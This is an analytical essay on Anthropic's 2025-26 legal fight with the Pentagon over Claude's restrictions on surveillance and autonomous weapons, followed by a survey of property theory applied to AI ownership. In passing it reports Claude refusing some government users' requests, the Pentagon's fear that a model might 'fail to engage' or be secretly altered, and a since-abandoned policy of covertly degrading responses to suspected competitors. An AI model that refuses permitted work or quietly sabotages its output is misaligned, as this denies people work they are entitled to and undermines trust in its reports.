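In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a contract allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI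 makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The department held that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term.

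Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

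On the afternoon of February 27, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." The government had chosen to exclude Anthropic rather than issue a DPA order, although it still told the company to keep serving the department for up to six months.

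Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The determinations relied on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive military information systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), whose exclusion power is in 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a FASCSA designation, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one there against that designation and one in California against most of the other measures.

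### The California ruling

In March, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic, mainly on three grounds. According to the law firm Jones Walker, each ground would have been enough by itself.

The first was free speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

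Lin found direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance." In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the § 3252 designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." On March 4, after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

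The government replied that the dispute concerned a contract term and that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin rejected this partly because the department had said in its own filing that it feared secret changes to the model whatever its contract allowed, so accepting the term would not have protected Anthropic. That inference is open to doubt, because the department could have come to distrust Anthropic over its position in the negotiations, whether or not the company published that position. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had questioned the retaliation theory in March, when the lawsuit was new.

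The government usually has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that it had gone well beyond that role by trying to stop defense contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated work. She also thought the measures would fail even under the more lenient test for that role, because they were far broader than the alleged risk required.

Lin's second ground was due process, the Fifth Amendment right to fair procedure. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to be considered for federal contracts, without prior notice or a hearing. A hearing could have made a difference, because Michael claimed in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access a model after deployment and that replacing one requires a new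 model. The government stopped defending this claim and argued instead that a future model might contain hard-to-detect changes. Lin answered that the department and its cloud providers test each model before deploying it.

The third ground was the statute, § 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that the definition didn't cover Anthropic and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority. Nothing in § 3252 let him order a boycott by every defense contractor. The department also admitted procedural errors. Lin found the decision arbitrary too. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. A supplier can be both, since losing an essential product would do the most harm, but the department had not based its decision on that reasoning.

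Anthropic lost its separation of powers claim, the one closest to the steel companies' winning argument in *Youngstown*. Jones Walker reports that Lin relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution.

Lin blocked the measures permanently but, as the news site MeriTalk noted, left the department free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means.

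### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

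FASCSA's definition of a supply chain risk is broader than the one in § 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" imply a bad motive. The majority disagreed, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, and held that a developer manipulates a model when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the developer's reasons.

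The two courts also stressed different facts. Lin emphasized that the restrictions on the Pentagon's version of Claude were purely contractual. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," so the department could reasonably worry that a defense system might "fail to engage" when needed (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Both statements can be true, because Anthropic can't change a model that the Pentagon has already deployed but can train the next one differently.

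The evidence that it would do so against the Pentagon's wishes was thin. The majority cited government users whose requests Claude had refused, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. In the California case, no one disputed that Amodei had told the department he did not object to that use. The D.C. Circuit was more willing than Lin to let the secretary act on a possible future risk.

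The majority found no retaliation because it believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy. It rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly notified the company, explained its reasons and let it contest the decision afterwards. It considered any procedural shortcomings harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed the result. That follows if the refusal itself was the risk, because Anthropic never denied refusing. But Lin understood the alleged risk to be sabotage, which the company could have tried to disprove at a hearing.

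The measures differ in scope, which explains part of the disagreement about speech. A department can more plausibly defend excluding a supplier from its own contracts than ordering all its contractors to boycott that supplier. But Lin also struck down the narrower § 3252 designation as retaliation. Hegseth signed it on the same day as the FASCSA determination, and it is hard to believe he had a different motive for each.

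### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as protection against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not think Congress meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat."

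Her objection is strong. Every software company decides how its product operates, so a definition that ignores motive could cover almost any supplier whose product has limits. FASCSA also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These requirements help a supplier only if judges examine the secretary's findings closely, which the majority did not do here. The majority's best answer is that a weapon that fails to fire is equally dangerous to soldiers whether its maker was malicious or principled. But the Pentagon can avoid that danger by buying from another company, without declaring the first one a security risk.

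Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also argues that the secretary bypassed the statute's notice requirements, and that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process precedents and overlooks evidence of retaliation.

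Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On November 18, the administration urged the full court to deny it, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending then.

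### Whether owning the weights protected the power to refuse

The newsletter Hyperdimensional saw the dispute as an attack on private property, but ownership of the weights did little work in either ruling.

| Ground | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory limits | For Anthropic | For the government |
| Free speech | For Anthropic | For the government |
| Due process | For Anthropic, because of its reputation and its eligibility for contracts | For the government |
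| Property | Lin did not reach Anthropic's property theory | No part in the reported reasoning |

A company that only resold another developer's model could have brought the same three claims that succeeded in California, because it would also have had a reputation to defend, a right to criticize the government and a right to be considered for contracts. A takings claim would have been difficult for Anthropic, since the government hadn't taken its weights and nobody has a property right in contracts they haven't won.

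Ownership still mattered outside the courtroom. Anthropic could refuse because it was the lawful source of Claude, and the government could not license the model from anyone else on better terms. The government also continued to seek Anthropic's technology. In April 2026, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

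The company's control over the weights counted against it in the D.C. Circuit. The majority treated the company's ability to train limits into its next model as the supply chain risk. If the ruling stands, a developer that can technically enforce its limits, and says it is willing to, is easier to exclude than one that has only written limits.

Lin ruled for Anthropic largely because the government had punished it for arguing in public. A developer that quietly refused the same contract term would have had a much weaker claim of retaliation for speech, and would have had to rely on due process and the wording of the statute.

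Anthropic kept its weights, both of its usage restrictions and, under the California injunction, its right to work for civilian agencies and to do unrelated business with defense contractors. That last right was worth a great deal, since the company had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It lost its place in the Pentagon's own systems and in contractors' defense work. The FASCSA restrictions remain in effect despite the California ruling, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Before any court had ruled, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

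## The argument that private ownership restrains the state

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, but it still owns Claude and decides what its contracts forbid. For more than three centuries, defenders of private property have argued that owners need this sort of independence from the state, and that it benefits everyone else too. They were mostly thinking of land, printing presses and pensions, so some parts of their argument fit AI better than others.

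### Locke and Madison on what government is for

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts with people living without a government. Locke thought they would already have duties to one another, such as not killing or harming others except to punish an offender, but that many would ignore these duties. In the part reprinted as *Of Property and Government*, he says people agree to live under a government because their enjoyment of property without one is "very unsafe, very unsecure." A government that takes property whenever it likes defeats the purpose for which they accepted it.

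In Locke's view, the government needs consent to take part of anyone's property, but a majority can give that consent through elected representatives, so no individual owner has a veto. He was mainly discussing taxes. If the same rule applies to model weights, a follower of Locke could object to a cabinet secretary who seized them on his own authority and still accept an act of Congress that did the same. The Supreme Court made much the same distinction in the steel seizure case.

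James Madison, later the fourth US president, used a much wider definition of property. In *Property*, an essay for the National Gazette in March 1792, he included a person's opinions, religious beliefs, safety and free choice of occupation, and called conscience "the most sacred of all property." A government that pays for the land it takes but punishes people for their opinions therefore still violates their property. Madison's definition fits the Anthropic dispute better than the ordinary one, because the company won in California over its speech and its right to fair procedure, and its ownership of the weights played little part.

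### Many owners as a protection for dissent

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that people can decide what to do with their lives only because control of land, factories and other productive assets is split among many people who act independently. He accepted that a private owner can coerce others, but thought that no private owner controls anyone's whole life the way a state that owned everything would. An epigraph in the book quotes a warning by Leon Trotsky, the exiled Russian revolutionary, that opposing a state that is the only employer means "death by slow starvation."

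Milton Friedman, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained the mechanism in *Capitalism and Freedom*, an essay from around 1960 that was reprinted in 1981. Someone who wants to promote an unpopular idea needs money, paper, a printer and a hall. In a market economy, he has to persuade only a few of the many people who could fund him, as Karl Marx persuaded Friedrich Engels. The paper merchant doesn't know or care what the customer will print. Under socialism, he would have to get all these things from the government he wants to replace.

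Friedman's main example is the Hollywood blacklist. From 1947, the film industry refused to employ about 150 people it suspected of communist sympathies. One of them, the screenwriter Dalton Trumbo, won an Academy Award under a false name. By 1959, according to a *Time* report Friedman quotes, blacklisted writers were secretly writing at least 15% of current Hollywood films. Their scripts made money, so some producers bought them despite the blacklist. Friedman found it hard to believe that a government film studio would have bought them.

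Friedman also thought that economic power is easier to spread than political power, because a country can gain a millionaire without losing one but can't easily have two presidents. His argument applies less well to frontier AI than to wealth in general. Advanced chips are scarce, so a developer that rents another hundred thousand leaves fewer for its rivals until foundries make more.

Friedman called private enterprise necessary but not sufficient for political freedom, and listed Fascist Italy, Fascist Spain and Tsarist Russia among the countries that had private enterprise without political freedom. Both he and Hayek assumed there would be many independent owners. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so its ownership is far more concentrated than what either of them was defending.

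### How government business erodes independence

Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, believed that Americans were losing their independence even though nobody was confiscating their property. In *The New Property* (1964), he called government "a gigantic syphon" that draws in wealth and pours it out again as benefits, jobs, contracts, franchises and licenses. In 1961 all levels of government spent about $165 billion, while the country's total personal income was about $416 billion. Some companies existed mainly to do business with the government.

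People held this new wealth on much weaker terms than a house or a savings account. Courts often treated it as a gift, which the government could withdraw or make conditional. Reich describes George Anastaplo, who passed the Illinois bar examination in 1950 but was denied admission to the bar because he refused to say whether he belonged to the Communist Party. The Supreme Court upheld the denial. The Pacifica Foundation broadcast controversial political views and then waited a long time for the government to renew its three radio licenses. Both still had the right to free speech, but using it put their livelihood at risk. Reich concluded that the government could in effect buy people's constitutional rights, and compared the arrangement to feudalism, in which vassals held land in return for loyalty.

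Ordinary property, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the government, which must justify interfering with what an owner does within certain limits. Someone who depends on a license has to justify himself to the government instead. Reich regarded property as something society creates on purpose to protect minorities from majorities, not as a natural right.

He also pointed out that companies dependent on the government often become its partners. A regulated industry may welcome rules that keep out competitors. Seattle, for example, licensed only a handful of jukebox operators but let each run many machines. An AI company with a valuable government contract might likewise prefer to use the state's power against its rivals rather than restrain that power.

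Reich wanted contracts, benefits and licenses to become rights. The Supreme Court went part of the way in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it required states to hold a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare payments (Resnik, *Constituting Security and Fairness*, 2020). But Super (2013) finds in *A New New Property* that people who depend on the government gained procedures without the security that landowners have. Government contractors are in a similar position. The court in California ruled that Anthropic should have had a hearing, but the hearing would not have entitled it to a contract.

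### The argument applied to AI

Dean Ball, the author of Hyperdimensional, was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. After leaving government, he criticized the administration's treatment of Anthropic. He asks readers to imagine that the military wants to buy every Google user's individual search records, to use however it likes, and threatens to designate Google a supply chain risk if the company objects. He sees no difference in principle between that and what the Pentagon told Anthropic.

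Ball defends a fairly modest right: a company that turns down the government's terms should lose the sale and nothing more. He notes that defense contracts often limit how the military may use a product. A manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions, and a communications company may exclude use in certain countries. But he considers the ban on domestic surveillance that Anthropic wanted closer to a policy than to a technical limit, and thinks the military should probably refuse such terms. It could have canceled the contract, advised its contractors to avoid similar terms, or written a procurement rule against them for classified AI systems.

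He also expects the government's conduct to raise AI companies' cost of capital and make foreign customers wary. On the economics podcast EconTalk (2026), he recalled telling foreign officials who distrusted Washington to think of themselves as dealing with Microsoft instead, which could reassure them only if Microsoft did not simply act for the US government.

Frazier relies on Locke's theory that people come to own things by mixing their labor with them. He predicts that users will put so much of their own work, files and values into AI tools that the tools will become a kind of personal property, which the government would need strong reasons to interfere with. But this argument supports users more than developers. Someone who has spent a year adapting a hosted model to her work has a claim to the result under Locke's theory, yet the developer still owns the weights and can withdraw the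 model. Locke also said people should leave "enough, and as good" for others and not take so much that it spoils. Frazier admits compute is unlikely to go unused, and says it is unclear what spoilage would mean for it.

Ben Thompson is much less hopeful, arguing in Stratechery that laws matter only when somebody has the power to enforce them. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson says, a company that controls it and dictates terms to the military is building a rival center of power that no government will tolerate. Political power has tended to follow property, as James Harrington argued in the seventeenth century, so a state has reason to worry about a company that owns something so powerful.

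Thompson's prediction about what governments will do doesn't justify their doing it. But if he is correct, private ownership will stop restraining the state once AI becomes important enough for the state to override the owners, which is when the restraint would matter most.

The restraint claim therefore needs more than a legal title to the weights. In practice, at least four conditions have to hold:

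1. Owners can do without the state's money and permission.
2. Some owners are willing to refuse the state.
3. Courts protect the owners who do.
4. The state can't easily get what it wants from somebody else.

### Whether AI companies can do without the state

Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's money, unlike the defense contractors Reich described. Its agreement, worth at most $200 million, came to less than half of 1% of its annualized revenue in mid-2026.

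But Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least ten times the value of the agreement. The government's power over the company came mostly from its influence over Anthropic's customers and cloud suppliers. Ball wonders whether Microsoft would have become the company it is today if the Pentagon had put even a narrow ban on Windows in the early 1990s.

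Officials can also apply pressure without issuing an order. Anthropic alleged in its lawsuit that officials had called its customers and encouraged them to leave. As Ball observes, suing over a phone call is very hard. Developers and their suppliers also depend on officials for export licenses, security clearances and grid connections. These closely resemble the licenses that worried Reich, and a company may never find out whether an official delayed one as punishment.

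The government also depends on the companies. Until February 2026, Claude was the only large language model available for classified work, and the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace it. Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because its other business was growing fast. A smaller developer with mostly government customers would have found refusing much harder.

### Whether owners will refuse

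The profit motive, which Friedman credited with defeating the Hollywood blacklist, does not make companies resist governments. The producer who bought Trumbo's script said he owed his stockholders the best script he could get. A chief executive who dislikes a government project may feel the same obligation to take the contract.

AI companies have sometimes refused government work, usually because their employees or founders objected. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work. Owners can also reverse their own promises without anyone else's approval, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

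Fear also discourages refusal, so a government doesn't have to punish many companies to influence the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that every American company should have protested loudly against the threats, and that the ones that didn't were probably afraid of being next. Their silence is weak evidence of fear, though, since some are Anthropic's competitors and others may have agreed with the Pentagon.

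Owners also refuse only the government uses they happen to dislike. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use, and Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A company's ownership of the weights doesn't protect people whom the government harms in ways the company accepts.

### Whether courts protect owners

The best-known historical evidence that secure property restrains a government comes from English government borrowing. Before 1688, English kings sometimes forced people to lend them money and repaid it late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million that he owed, mostly to London bankers. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament took firmer control of the government's finances, and the crown soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will.

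Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that these changes made the government's promises to repay believable. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £78 million in 1750. Meanwhile, the interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

Later historians have questioned how much of this was due to the revolution of 1688. Gregory Clark (1996) studied returns on land and other private assets from 1540 to 1800 and found no sign that the revolution had made them safer, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for about four decades and moved with wars and Dutch interest rates. David Stasavage attributes cheap credit partly to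 the Whigs, the party that many of the government's creditors supported. On his account, lenders were safest when their allies were in power. If the same applies to companies, ownership would protect a company less when its managers support the opposition.

The English case still helps explain when an owner's refusal to deal with the state can restrain it. The government kept needing new loans, so mistreating its lenders would have made it harder to borrow later. A government that wants each new generation of AI models has a similar reason to treat developers well.

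The lenders kept the government from defaulting but restrained it in little else. Britain borrowed largely to fight wars, and it could fight longer ones because lenders trusted it. Similarly, a state that respects the property of AI companies may end up with better AI, and so more power over people who own no AI companies.

Elsewhere, some very rich owners have had no protection from the state. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and controlled Yukos, which produced about a fifth of the country's oil. He also funded opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, and he spent ten years in prison. The tax authorities claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos and in December 2004 auctioned its main production business for about $9.4 billion. An unknown company won the auction, and Rosneft, the state oil company, bought that company within days. In 2014 an arbitration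 tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

The Chinese government humbled Jack Ma, the founder and owner of the payments company Ant Group, without taking his shares. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Ant was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, valuing the company at more than $300 billion. Regulators halted the listing two days before trading was due to start. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of the company, and his voting rights fell from more than 50% to about 6%. A share buyback later that year valued Ant at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of the earlier figure.

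These two cases show that wealth isn't enough to restrain a government. They don't show how often governments override rich owners, because they are famous for how badly the owners lost. Neither man could expect a court in his country to rule against the government. In the United States, a judge suspended most of the measures against Anthropic within weeks, though another court upheld the Pentagon's designation. Private ownership seems to restrain mainly those governments that judges and legislatures already restrain, and in the United States it does so unevenly.

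### Whether the state can find another supplier

An owner can withhold its own assets from the state, but it can't stop other companies from supplying equivalents. In Ball's example, Google's refusal would be effective because no other company has its users' search records. But several companies can supply a capable language model.

Suppose that n companies could each supply the model a government wants, and that each refuses with probability r, regardless of what the others do. The probability that all of them refuse is r multiplied by itself n times, or rⁿ. The government therefore finds at least one willing supplier with this probability:

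P = 1 − rⁿ

If each company refuses 80% of the time, r = 0.8. The table also gives the Herfindahl index, the measure of market concentration used earlier for compute, assuming suppliers of equal size.

| Suppliers | Chance that the government finds a willing one | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 36% | 5,000 |
| 3 | 49% | 3,333 |
| 5 | 67% | 2,000 |
| 10 | 89% | 1,000 |

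With five suppliers, each would have to refuse about 96% of the time to keep the government's chance of success to 20%. Adding owners makes the market less concentrated but also makes any one owner's refusal less important.

This is a problem for anyone who uses Hayek and Friedman to defend a developer's veto. Trumbo needed only one producer to buy his script, so having more producers improved his chances, and a government that wants a surveillance tool benefits from having many sellers in the same way. Having many owners therefore does little to deny AI to the government. It still protects people in the way Hayek had in mind, because capturing one developer doesn't give a government control over everyone's access to AI.

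The value of r is illustrative, and n depends on what the government needs. For classified work, n was one until early 2026, which made Anthropic's refusal much more powerful than it would have been in the commercial market.

The assumption that companies decide independently is also doubtful. If all five always made the same decision, perhaps because they shared a professional norm or hired from the same small group of researchers, the government's chance of success would stay at 20%. Rivalry raises that chance, because one company's refusal leaves a contract for another to win. If exactly one of the five agreed each time, the government would always succeed, even though each company would still refuse 80% of the time on average.

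Punishing a company that refuses can also help the government find a willing supplier. Suppose the first of five companies it approaches refuses with probability 0.8, and the punishment for refusing is so severe that the other four would each refuse with probability only 0.5. The government's chance of finding a willing supplier is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5⁴, or 95%. A law against the use would avoid this problem because it would bind every supplier and the government.

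### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Late on February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, OpenAI said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Stratechery. The timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was afraid, saw an opportunity, or would have signed anyway. But OpenAI clearly knew about the dispute with Anthropic, so the two companies' decisions were not independent in the way the formula assumes.

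OpenAI still sought limits, but its deal relied on technical safeguards rather than the contractual prohibitions Anthropic had wanted, according to Ball, who in March described the deal as at least an agreement in principle. OpenAI would control how its models were deployed, and could train a model to recognize in real time that a request amounted to domestic mass surveillance and refuse it.

If such safeguards work, they could restrain the Pentagon more effectively than Anthropic's contractual limits did. But the Pentagon wants its suppliers to permit all lawful uses, and much of what ordinary people would call mass surveillance is lawful. Ball gives the example of phone location data, which weather apps collect and sell. The government can legally buy this data, and until recently a shortage of analysts was the main obstacle to using it on a large scale. Safeguards that blocked its analysis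 would therefore conflict with the Pentagon's demand, while those that blocked only unlawful uses would add little to existing law except better enforcement.

OpenAI's approach also carries a legal risk that became clear only in September. Its safeguards depend on the kind of training that the D.C. Circuit treated as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon has accepted those safeguards so far, but if it changed its mind, as it did about Anthropic's terms, it could try to exclude OpenAI on the same ground.

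Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep frontier AI off the Pentagon's classified systems. But it made the Pentagon spend time and money replacing Claude and defending itself in court, and it let the public learn which restrictions the Pentagon had wanted to remove.

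## The argument that ownership gives private holders power over the public

The right that let Anthropic turn down the Pentagon also lets it turn down a hospital, a newspaper or a university, usually without giving a reason. People who argue that ownership concentrates power worry about these other refusals. They can draw on arguments that go back to the seventeenth century, most of them from writers who did not want to abolish private property.

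### Harrington on land and power

Harrington argued in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that political power follows the ownership of land. People need bread, so they serve whoever feeds them. If one man owns about three quarters of a country's land, the country will be an absolute monarchy, as Harrington thought the Ottoman Empire was. If a nobility owns that much, the king has to share power with it. If so many people own land that no small group outweighs the rest, the country will be a republic. A government that doesn't fit the distribution of property has to rely on force and usually doesn't last.

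Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that agreements and laws mean nothing without armed force to back them. Harrington answered that this force depends on an army, that an army "is a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed," and that whoever owns the land that feeds it therefore controls it.

Harrington considered money a weaker basis for power than land because it has no "root or foothold," though he made an exception for trading cities such as Genoa. By that standard, compute is more like land than weights are. Data centers stay where they are, nobody can copy them, and weights are useless without them. A modern follower of Harrington would worry more about the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute than about a developer that owns only weights.

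The theory is hard to test. Yukos owned a large part of Russia's oil industry and the state took it anyway, but Harrington could reply that governments sometimes redistribute property by force to suit themselves. He also wrote that a nobility that outweighs the people destroys a popular government, while one that doesn't is "the very life and soul of it." On this view, large AI owners could protect a republic or ruin it, depending on how much they own compared with everyone else.

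### The right to exclude as power over people

Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, an owner's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. Cohen (1927), in *Property and Sovereignty*, argued that ruling over things also means ruling over people. A property right is a relation between the owner and other people, and its essence is the right to exclude them. The law makes everybody else ask a farmer's permission to use his field, though it doesn't guarantee that he can plow it himself. The more others need the field, the more he can demand for letting them use it.

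In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) argued that the government helps give owners power over other people. People are free to refuse an owner's terms, but the law makes their alternatives worse. Someone pays five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law forbids eating them without the owner's consent. The same rule applies to all the food and farmland in the country, so a worker without property has to accept some employer's terms.

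An AI developer's power over its users depends on the same kind of enforcement. A user who hacked into the service after losing an account could go to prison, and a company that ran stolen weights could face a trade secret lawsuit. Private ownership is therefore less of an alternative to state power than the restraint claim suggests, because governments create and enforce the owners' rights.

Hale's argument also suggests a way to estimate how much power an owner has over a particular customer. Suppose the customer gains v from the model it uses now and would gain w from the best alternative, and that switching would cost s. The owner can impose extra costs or unwelcome conditions up to this amount before the customer leaves:

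power = v − w + s

A law firm might gain $10,000 a month from its current model and $9,000 from a rival's, with switching costs equivalent to $2,000 a month. The current model's owner could then make its terms up to $3,000 a month worse before the firm would be better off leaving. The owner would have no power over the firm if the rival's model were just as good and switching were free, but could take almost the whole $10,000 if no alternative existed. Users who can't move their accumulated history to a competitor face higher switching costs, which gives the owner power over them even in a market with several good models.

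Customers can also pressure the owner by withholding their money, and workers by withholding their labor. Hale thought such counter-coercion considerably reduced what factory owners could demand. A small law firm can put little pressure on a frontier developer, while Amazon and Google, which handle almost half of Anthropic's sales, can put a great deal on Anthropic.

According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay in a libertarian newsletter, both progressive legal scholars and conservative critics of liberalism now quote Hale to condemn capitalism. But Hale wrote that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. He thought that handing a factory to public officials would "merely transfer the constraining power to a different set of persons." Cohen compared property to traffic rules, which restrict every driver but may leave them all freer to move. He wanted people to judge owners' power by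 the standards they apply to any other form of government.

*Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, a later response to Cohen, adds that what owners want from the state depends on whom they are dealing with. They want its help against strangers and trading partners, but prefer it to hold back when they deal with neighbors or with people who share the property. An AI company likewise expects courts to act against thieves and customers who break their contracts, but may not want a regulator to intervene when a town complains about its data center.

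### Pettit on domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gives one standard for judging an owner's power. He defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, without having to consider that person's interests. By this standard, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill.

Pettit would object to private ownership of closed weights because the developer can change what a model refuses, replace the model or close an account, and the user has no say. A promise to behave well wouldn't remove the objection. He would object to private ownership of compute for a similar reason, because developers who rent chips are in the same position as the users. Anthropic's long contracts protect it fairly well against arbitrary decisions by its cloud suppliers, but a start-up that rents by the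 hour has much less protection.

A republican would dislike the kind of power Anthropic had under a policy it later abandoned, which let it secretly make some of its product's responses worse when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make." Researchers' criticism made Anthropic reverse course, so it wasn't entirely free to do as it liked, but nobody outside the company could have ordered the reversal.

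Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution*, makes the same complaint about a decision that she thinks may well have been responsible. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it to the public. Stanger compares this kind of private power to that of the East India Company, which collected taxes, raised armies and ran courts for millions of people before the British Crown took over. The comparison is a stretch, since AI companies have no armies and their users can leave, though not always easily.

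Pettit doesn't object to markets in which people can easily go elsewhere. He also worries about domination by the state, so his theory gives no automatic reason to prefer a government owner. The theory supports giving users notice, reasons and a way to appeal, whoever owns the weights.

### Anderson on private government

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most American companies are governments, because their managers give orders and punish people who disobey. She calls a government private when the people under it have no say in how it operates and can't hold it to account. She doesn't think the freedom to quit solves this, and compares that argument to saying that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

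Anderson's theory applies most directly to the people who work for AI developers. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. This sort of pressure especially affects employees who would otherwise warn the public about a dangerous model.

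Private ownership of weights can also strengthen other companies' power over their workers. Marciniak observes that a few suppliers of workplace AI can standardize the way many employers measure performance and decide on hiring, scheduling and dismissal. A worker who wants to challenge a dismissal may find that even the employer can't inspect the system behind it.

Anderson's theory fits ordinary users less well because they don't take orders from the developer, although the developer can punish them by closing their accounts. The theory also gives little reason to object to private ownership of chips, except where the owner uses them to control people's work.

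### Brandeis on bigness

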